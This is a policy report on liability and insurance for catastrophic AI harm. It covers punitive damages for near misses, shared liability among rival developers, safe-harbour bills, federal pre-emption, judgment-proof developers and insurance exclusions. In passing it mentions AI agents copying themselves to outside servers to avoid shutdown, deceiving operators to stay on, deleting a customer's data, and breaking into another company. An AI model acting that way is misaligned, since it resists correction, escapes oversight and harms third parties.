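### Punitive damages for near misses

Trout's rule covers disasters that somebody could pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, up to and including human extinction. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a model causes a smaller harm that reveals it, even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

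Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a warning case, in which an agent copies itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown and does $50 million of damage. Warning cases would happen once a century on average, so a court would have to award $10 billion in each one to collect an average of $100 million a year.

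Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out a formula for dividing this charge among cases. In its simplest form, it is:

Punitive damages = N × (C ÷ T)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. C is the ordinary compensation due in the case before the court, and T is the total ordinary compensation the developer could expect to owe across all payable cases. In the example, N is $100 million a year, C is $50 million and T is $500,000 a year (1 per cent of $50 million). C is 100 times T, so the award is 100 times N, or $10 billion.

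If the developer halves the risk of catastrophe, N falls to $50 million and the award falls to $5 billion. If it halves only the chance of a warning case, T halves and the award doubles to $20 billion, so on average the developer saves nothing on punitive damages. But if it eliminates warning cases altogether, it never pays punitive damages, even if the catastrophic risk is as high as before.

Weil accepts that this is a problem. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes that awards depend heavily on how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. An agent deceiving its operators to stay switched on would then lead to a large award, while a crash caused by a self-driving car's faulty sensor would lead to a small one or none. This makes it less profitable to suppress accidents unrelated to the larger risk, but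 it does not help if a developer trains its model to behave well only in the situations most likely to end in court.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that suitable warning cases may be hard to find, and that the awards would give developers only a vague signal about what to fix. Trout would prefer the government to cover the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk. The awards might be unconstitutional too. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 200 times those damages. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's awards would charge a company for harm to outsiders that had not happened. A legislature might avoid some of these difficulties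 by enacting the charge as a fee with a fixed formula.

Someone would still have to estimate N. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance, and a jury in a warning case would face a similar problem. It would know more about how the model fails, but not how often such a failure would cost $1 trillion. If the jury put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, the award would be $100 billion, but if it put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the award would be $1 billion.

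No insurer could set a sensible premium for an award that might vary a hundredfold depending on a jury's guess. Even the $10 billion award is half the total loss that Trout thinks insurers could mostly cover in a catastrophe. California and several other states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, on the ground that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. And if one court accepted a high estimate of N, claimants would cite it against every developer with a similar model, so an insurer could face several huge claims at once. Weil still wants developers to carry insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his framework as combining punitive damages, strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. In practice, the insurance would probably cover only compensatory damages.

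Chen's economic model partly supports the idea. In the model, charging more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can discourage excessive autonomy in AI products and make society better off, even when it reduces research. But if research can target extreme risks specifically, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### Making rivals pay

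*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, wants to give developers a financial reason to watch one another, as the title of a companion piece suggests: *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025). Rivals understand the technology better than most insurers or regulators. They can test each other's public models, and they often hire each other's staff.

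If a developer owes $100 billion but can pay only $30 billion, and four rivals split the rest equally, each rival pays $17.5 billion for a disaster it did not cause. The developer at fault loses $30 billion, as it would without the rule, so any extra pressure on it must come from the rivals.

That pressure may be weak. If the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, each rival's expected loss is $17.5 million a year. If inspecting the careless developer cost $30 million a year and prevented the disaster, the rivals would together save $70 million a year, but none would save enough to justify paying for the inspections alone. They would need a joint body with access to every member's systems, and members would worry about trade secrets. An agreement among competitors to delay a model could also break antitrust law.

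American nuclear operators have shown that joint inspection can work. Trout describes how their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility did not heed its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which forced out the utility's top executives. But most nuclear utilities did not compete for the same customers, while frontier developers compete intensely and have more to gain from exaggerating a rival's faults.

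Insurers would probably dislike the rule. A careful developer's insurer can examine its own customer but not that customer's rivals, and one disaster could produce claims on every developer's coverage tower. The bill could also bankrupt a second developer, leaving the remaining three to pay more. Capping each developer's share would limit both problems, but victims would receive less.

### Shields and safe harbours

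In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, a safe harbour that would protect AI companies from liability for catastrophes if they met certain conditions. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reported that critics thought the bill unusually permissive.

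The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would exempt the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. Either somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

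The bill would therefore protect a developer that had merely been negligent. For example, a developer might carelessly release a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. The victims' families could sue under ordinary law if 99 people died, but not if 100 did. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill does not say how good they have to be.

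Supporters can argue that the shield rewards developers for publishing their safety plans and spares them from ruin over an honest mistake. The bill also suits companies that want one set of rules. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify for the shield by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

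Weil and Arnold had argued against such shields a year earlier. They said it would be historically unusual to protect companies from suit in return for light measures like transparency, and that developers would have much less reason to take any precaution the law did not list. They also pointed out that insurance depends on liability. If a safe harbour removes the liability, premiums no longer reflect the risk, even where the law requires developers to buy cover. SB 3444 would make catastrophes easy to insure mainly because insurers would seldom have to pay. The shield might not hold outside Illinois, however, since a court in another state could apply that state's law to its residents' injuries.

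The bill never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate repeatedly extended the committee's deadline, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the negotiations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has argued that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. State officials enforce SB 315, and it does not give victims a right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

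Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a narrower version. Developers could choose to have a private body certify them, and in return nobody could bring a tort claim against them over a user's misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the patients could not sue the developer in tort. People harmed by their own use of a model could still sue, and consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes would still apply. Ball thinks developers should be liable for less of what their users do, and he offers the protection as a reason to get certified.

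Ball also suggests a milder option, in which courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under either version, an insurer that trusted the certifier could use certification to sort its customers. But certifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to set easy tests, and under a full safe harbour no jury would review their work in a misuse case.

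### Would Congress override these rules?

Congress can pre-empt (override) state tort law. None of the main federal bills of 2026 would plainly abolish ordinary claims against developers, though some have no published text.

The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. A state statute that made only frontier developers strictly liable would not qualify for that exception, but it would probably survive because it would require developers to pay for harm, which falls outside the three areas.

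The bill could still affect lawsuits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the state laws the bill targets, so claimants might no longer be able to cite a breach of SB 53 as evidence of negligence. They could instead cite a breach of the bill's own duties. The largest developers would have to hire licensed inspectors to report on weaknesses in their safeguards at least every six months. The developers would also have to publish redacted copies of these reports, which could help a claimant if one had described the failure that later caused the harm.

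The bill would shield licensed inspectors from liability. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an inspector that had assessed the model only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and not even then if the inspector had followed the rules. This should make it easier for inspectors to get insurance, but a lax inspector would have little to fear beyond losing its licence. The sponsors' summary lists no similar protection for developers.

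On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

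Other proposals could change liability more. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty or whether the override would cover tort claims. If only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also blocked tort claims, victims would be worse off than they are now.

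The FRONTIER Act came from a wider House package that includes a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the ban would leave general consumer-protection, privacy and civil-rights statutes in place. A developer might argue that the ban covers a state law imposing strict liability for training a model.

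Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March, is the proposal most favourable to claimants. It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, including for purely financial harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Developers and deployers who both contributed to a harm would be jointly liable, and contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be void. Insurers would face more claims from more kinds of victims, without a cap.

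The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An insurer would be unwise to assume that these measures will block tort claims.

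### One disaster under each rule

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a power grid and destroys $100 billion of other people's property. The model's developer was careless but not reckless. It has $30 billion and no insurance beyond what the rule requires.

| Rule | Victims receive | Pressure to take care | Effect on insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current negligence law | $30 billion, if they prove carelessness | No extra penalty for damage above $30 billion | Insurers must predict verdicts |
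| Trout's rule, with a $50 billion cap and $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $50 billion, without proof of carelessness | More money at stake, but $20 billion of it is the insurer's | One defendant and a known maximum |
| Weil's punitive damages with strict liability | $30 billion, less any earlier punitive awards | Grows with the catastrophic risk, if courts can estimate it | Punitive awards are largely uninsurable |
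| Friedman's shared liability, added to negligence | $100 billion, if they prove carelessness and rivals can pay $70 billion | Extra pressure comes only from rivals | Insurers cover companies they cannot inspect |
| SB 3444 | Nothing, if the developer met the conditions | Little reason to do more than publish and follow a protocol | Insurers have little left to cover |
| Ball's safe harbour | Same as current law, because no user misused the model | Depends on the certifier's standards | Certification may help insurers to sort customers |

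Insurability alone is a poor test, since SB 3444 makes developers easy to insure by leaving victims unpaid. Among the rules that compensate victims, Trout's is the easiest to insure, but half the loss in this example lies above the cap. Friedman's rule would cover the rest if the rivals could pay it without going bankrupt. Of these rules, only Weil's would charge a developer for damage that nobody could ever pay for, though it relies on estimates that courts do not yet have.

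A legislature could combine these proposals. Weil contributed to the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, which says that insuring the most extreme risks will require purpose-built institutions. Its options include special liability rules, a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. But the proposals can also conflict. Under Weil's rule, a developer might pay $10 billion to the victims of a near miss and then have $10 billion less for the victims of a later catastrophe.

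## What happens when the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A company is judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay the damages it may owe. Even a rich developer could be judgment-proof if its model caused a large enough catastrophe. Victims would not be fully compensated, and the developer might take less care to prevent such a catastrophe because it would expect to pay only part of the damages.

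### The judgment-proof problem

The standard economic model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, later restated it more simply in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Under strict liability, a firm chooses the level of precaution that minimises:

x + p(x) × min(h, A)

The firm minimises x + p(x) × min(h, A), where x is the cost of precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of precaution, h is the harm an accident would cause, and A is the firm's assets. The term min(h, A) is the smaller of h and A. Society would be better off if the firm minimised x + p(x) × h. The two formulas give the same answer if the firm can pay for all the harm. If it can't, it behaves as if the harm were only as large as its assets.

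Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and could cut that chance to 0.5 per cent by spending $300 million a year. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $20 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution would save it only $100 million a year (0.5 per cent of $20 billion), and it would decline. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $60 billion of assets.

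The developer may also start projects that it should avoid altogether. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, so it would go ahead with a project that earned it $400 million. Even with the precaution, that project would cost society $800 million a year: $300 million for the precaution and $500 million for the remaining expected harm.

Shavell found that firms take more care under negligence than under strict liability, because negligence frees a firm from liability if it takes reasonable care. If courts treated the $300 million precaution as reasonable care, buying it would save the developer 1 per cent of its assets a year instead of 0.5 per cent, so the developer would buy it once it had $30 billion in assets. This assumes that a court could identify the right precaution, which would be difficult for the worst risks of frontier AI.

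A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure itself. If the developer with $20 billion in assets bought cover for the full $100 billion in damage, four-fifths of its premium would go toward damage it would never have had to pay for. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm buys no cover.

The later paper adds some qualifications. Victims cannot collect money that a firm has already spent on precautions, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. In the example, this effect is worth only $1.5 million a year. Future profits matter more, since a firm that could lose them has more at stake than its current assets. Customers may also refuse to buy a dangerous product, so the problem is worst when the victims are third parties. But Shavell notes that firms can sometimes shield their assets from claims, for example by moving a risky activity into a subsidiary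 that owns very little.

As evidence of the problem outside AI, Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling, that found firms respond to the limit on what they can lose.

### Could frontier developers pay?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines whether each developer could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company.

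Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid the damages, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, might have too, though Trout thought it the start-up most likely to raise the money. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, probably also lacked the cash, and its investors might have rescued it or rushed to sell. xAI looked safer because of Elon Musk's personal wealth and the company's supercomputer. Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem, contrary to Trout's earlier papers.

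The figures for the start-ups soon went out of date. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $20 billion judgment would have taken almost all of it. By 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Its $80.7 billion loss for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and as Anthropic's value rose, it had to record the notes' higher value as a loss under accounting rules.

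Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It had also agreed to sell $26 billion of shares to a group of chip and cloud companies if the IPO went ahead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026). If Anthropic received all of that money, it now has roughly $240 billion, before subtracting fees and any net spending since June.

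OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its position is harder to judge. Leaked accounts for 2025 showed an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). Jin reported that OpenAI lost another $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*), while the Financial Times put that quarter's loss at $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*).

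But OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March, which it is on track to use up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). It raised another $11 billion in November. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026)). If investors have paid in all they promised, OpenAI would have about $88 billion left at the end of 2026 and $48 billion a year later, plus whatever it had before 2026. It could probably pay $20 billion today, but it will become less able to pay each year unless it raises more.

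xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $86 billion in its own flotation in June. A parent company does not usually have to pay its subsidiary's debts, however, so victims might have to show that SpaceX itself did something wrong, or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies. The same problem could arise with Google DeepMind and its parent, Alphabet. Trout's results for the technology giants assume that victims could reach the whole group's money.

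A developer could also fail before it ran out of cash, because it has other bills. Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could cost up to $807 billion (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026). It can cancel some of them, including a deal with SpaceX. But it has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over about a decade, and must pay much of this even if it doesn't use the capacity (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). That averages about $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. If a catastrophe halved its revenue, the remaining $34 billion would not cover those payments. Many customers could leave quickly because they have no long-term contracts.

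The last column of this table gives rough estimates of the loss that would bankrupt each company if investors did not provide more money.

| Company | $20 billion loss, Trout's 2025 result | $20 billion loss, late 2026 | Size of loss that would probably bankrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Survives | Survives | Several hundred billion dollars or more |
| Anthropic | Probably fails unless investors help | Survives | $150 billion to $250 billion |
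| OpenAI | Unclear | Probably survives | $50 billion to $90 billion |
| xAI | Safer than other start-ups | Survives if SpaceX pays | Tens of billions of dollars or more, if SpaceX pays |
| Smaller developers | Probably fail | Probably fail | Less than $20 billion |

Trout's doubts about Anthropic and OpenAI no longer hold for a $20 billion loss, but they still apply to larger ones. In the earlier example, with $100 billion of possible harm, Anthropic could now pay the whole sum, so it would buy the $300 million precaution. OpenAI would also buy it if it had $88 billion, because the precaution would save it $440 million a year. If OpenAI had $48 billion, it would save only $240 million a year and would decline. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, halving the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only $1.2 billion to Anthropic.

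### What victims receive in a bankruptcy

When an American company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop and everyone it owes submits a claim to the bankruptcy court. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, along with certain debts such as some wages and taxes. Victims are usually unsecured creditors, who share what remains with suppliers and ordinary bondholders in proportion to what each is owed. Shareholders are paid last and often get nothing.

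Suppose a developer has $240 billion and owes victims $300 billion. It files for bankruptcy and abandons its cloud contracts, and its suppliers claim $200 billion in damages. The claims total $500 billion, so each creditor receives 48 cents per dollar claimed and the victims get $144 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would have received the full $240 billion.

Secured borrowing reduces the victims' share further, because a lender that holds a data centre as collateral has first claim on it. Creditors cannot sell leased equipment at all, because the developer doesn't own it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. The conversion of Anthropic's notes into shares leaves more for the victims, because shareholders are paid after them.

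Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but victims could not collect that sum. Market value is the price of all a company's shares, which belong to investors who do not have to pay the company's debts. A company can sell new shares to pay claims, which works well when the claims are modest. At that valuation, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by selling a stake of just over 1 per cent.

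But after a catastrophe, the shares might be worth very little. Suppose a developer owes victims $400 billion and its business is worth $300 billion. Buyers of new shares would lose the first $100 billion they put in, because it would go to the victims. Selling the business in parts may not raise much either. Most of a start-up's assets are intangible, such as its algorithms and brand, and Trout points out that these are hard to sell when a company fails. Its staff can also leave for rivals, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

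Victims may do better if the company stays in business. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and emerged in 1988, after creating a trust to pay victims and giving it a large stake in the company. But the trust soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid new claimants a tenth or less of what their claims are worth.

Liability insurance would help, because the developer's other creditors generally cannot take money that an insurer owes to victims. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

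### Why a developer that could pay might still be careless

Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout's reason is that the judgment-proof model leaves out competition, future profits and what the people in charge believe. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in finding problems that insurers could correct, but economists have studied all of these problems in other industries.

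A developer may take less care if it expects the government to pay part of the cost of a disaster. Economists call this charity hazard. Besides a bailout, the government might provide emergency services, compensate victims or give the company generous contracts afterwards. If Anthropic expected taxpayers to bear half of a $100 billion loss, the $300 million precaution would save it only $250 million a year and would no longer be worth buying.

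Trout thinks such help is becoming more likely as governments come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. But an angry public might demand punishment instead. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but Trout found little sign that they received much charity.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety work and discourages others. Making fewer factual errors will attract customers to a developer's model, but reducing a remote risk to strangers will attract few. Precautions can also cause delays. Suppose the $300 million precaution held up a new model, and rivals took a tenth of one month's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $570 million, so the precaution would cost the company $870 million and save it $500 million. Most of the lost revenue would not be a loss to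 society, because the customers would buy from someone else.

Trout argues that racing has led to neglect, citing reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control superhuman AI. The newsletter thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus closely and found that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. OpenAI's statement that it has paused training its most capable models is evidence to the contrary. CNA reported that Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety.

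Safety research often costs much more to do than to copy. If a new way of controlling AI agents cost $400 million to develop and saved each of five developers $150 million in expected damages, it would be worth $750 million in total, but no developer would fund it alone. Companies pay to refine established methods, such as training models on human feedback, partly because this improves their products. Trout expects the shortage of safety research to be worst in exploratory work, which may not help any current product.

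Developers also share a reputation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 hurt every nuclear operator in the United States, including the careful ones. A careless AI developer would likewise suffer only part of the harm if it turned the public against AI. A shared reputation can lead companies to police one another, but also to hide problems. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other operators pressed them to settle.

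Finally, a developer may underestimate the risk. If it believed the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident was 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, halving it would seem to save only $50 million, and the developer would decline the precaution no matter how rich it was. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that companies in young industries tend to manage rare disasters worse than companies in industries that have already had one.

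Some leaders of frontier developers acknowledge the danger. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. But they may be too confident that their own company can avoid it. Such overconfidence matters more as the number of developers grows. If ten companies independently assessed equally dangerous models, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its model was safe, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would release its model. The threat of larger damages might not stop that company, because it would not expect to owe any.

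## The cover that developers and their customers can buy

Frontier developers hold much the same insurance policies as other large companies, according to Hindustan Times, and so do most of the businesses that use their models. Insurers wrote most of the wording in these policies before generative AI became common, so coverage for an AI loss often depends on terms written without AI in mind.

### The ordinary policies

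General liability insurance is the type of insurance most likely to pay when an AI system physically injures someone. Under the standard form, CG 00 01, Coverage A is for injury and property damage, and would apply to a claim like the Raine family's suit against OpenAI. A claim like Wolf River Electric's defamation suit against Google would come under Coverage B. But Coverage A requires an "occurrence", roughly an accident, and National Law Review expects disputes over whether harm by an AI system is one. Coverage B includes copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertisements, so it excludes most suits over training data.

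Technology errors and omissions insurance (E&O) covers customers' financial losses when a company's product or service fails. If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS over the bookings that an AI agent deleted, E&O would probably be PocketOS's best chance of coverage, because general liability insurance excludes electronic data. But insurers may argue that work done by an AI system is not the professional service they agreed to cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a note about a patient, who then dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the case is an ordinary malpractice claim. If the note went into a prescription order without anyone reading it, the doctor's insurer has stronger grounds to refuse the claim.

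Cyber insurance pays for investigating a security breach, restoring data and compensating people whose information leaked. Insurers usually word these policies on the assumption that there was an intruder, but PocketOS had none, because its own agent used a valid credential. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that a cyber policy might therefore not pay at all. Leading cyber insurers have begun to add wording that covers security failures caused by AI, but often with a low sublimit, which is a cap within the main policy limit. A company with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim.

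Hugging Face's own cyber policy had a better chance of paying when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because there was an intruder. But according to Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, it is far from clear that current policy wordings cover the acts of a fully autonomous agent. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider community, and OpenAI has not agreed, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI's liability insurers would be unlikely to fund such a contribution unless it settled a legal claim.

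Directors and officers insurance (D&O) covers claims that a company's leaders ran it badly or misled investors. A board that ignored warnings about a model, or a company that exaggerated what its AI could do, might face such claims. Policies usually exclude deliberate deception. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny D&O cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under a voluntary industry agreement. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

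D&O and E&O policies are usually claims-made, which can leave a claim uncovered after a merger. Suppose a larger company buys a chatbot maker in June, and a family sues over conversations in May and July. The policy that covers the old company's past conduct may exclude any claim that also involves later conduct, while the new policy may exclude claims that involve earlier conduct. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, said in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that this is the gap AI companies most often overlook. He also warned that what a company tells an underwriter about its testing and oversight can become a warranty, which lets the insurer refuse a claim if the statement was wrong.

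A table by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but this count overstates the gaps in cover because policies specialise. Even if each risk were fully covered by exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still count as excluded. The gaps that matter are risks that no policy covers, and CSIS reports that some AI risks fall into this group.

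### Silent coverage

A policy that neither names a risk nor excludes it provides silent coverage. More than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent, according to the broker Aon. Silent coverage helps policyholders, who can argue that their policy covers an injury whatever caused it. Insurers dislike it because they have collected no premium for the risk.

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, which older property and liability policies did not mention, so businesses could claim for them. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, pressed its insurers to either cover cyber losses explicitly or exclude them (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026). American insurers had already been adding exclusions to general liability policies, and specialist cyber insurance developed alongside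 them. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and very low limits, and CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature.

A hacked company can usually show that it was hacked, but AI's role in a loss can be harder to establish. AI might be the cause, the tool someone used, the product that failed or just part of the background. Replacement cover is also scarcer for AI. When insurers excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. A review by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no equivalent cover for AI risks for building contractors from insurers operating under ordinary state licences.

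### The exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts CG 00 01, published standard exclusions for generative AI in 2025, for use from January 2026. The exclusions define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, a trade association for insurance agents.

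CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so physical harm stays covered. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate form for businesses that insure their products and finished work. A bakery that accepted CG 40 47 would lose very little, but a frontier developer would lose almost all its general liability cover for harm done by its models. The developer would still be covered for ordinary accidents, such as a visitor falling on the stairs at its offices.

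General liability insurance is usually occurrence cover, so these forms do not affect injuries that happened before an insurer added them to a policy. Adam Raine died in April 2025. If OpenAI had occurrence cover then, its insurer cannot use a 2026 exclusion to refuse the claim over his death.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It also excludes claims over failing to notice that someone else's material came from AI, or breaching a legal duty over the use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG and Great American also asked regulators for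 permission to exclude AI risks. AIG told Illinois regulators that AI claims would probably increase. It has since said it has no plans to use the exclusion and that it adopts the standard forms automatically.

An exclusion goes through several stages before it costs a policyholder money. The insurer files the wording with a state, which approves it or lets it take effect. An underwriter then has to attach it to a particular policy, normally at renewal. After a loss, the insurer has to rely on it, and a court may have to decide whether it applies.

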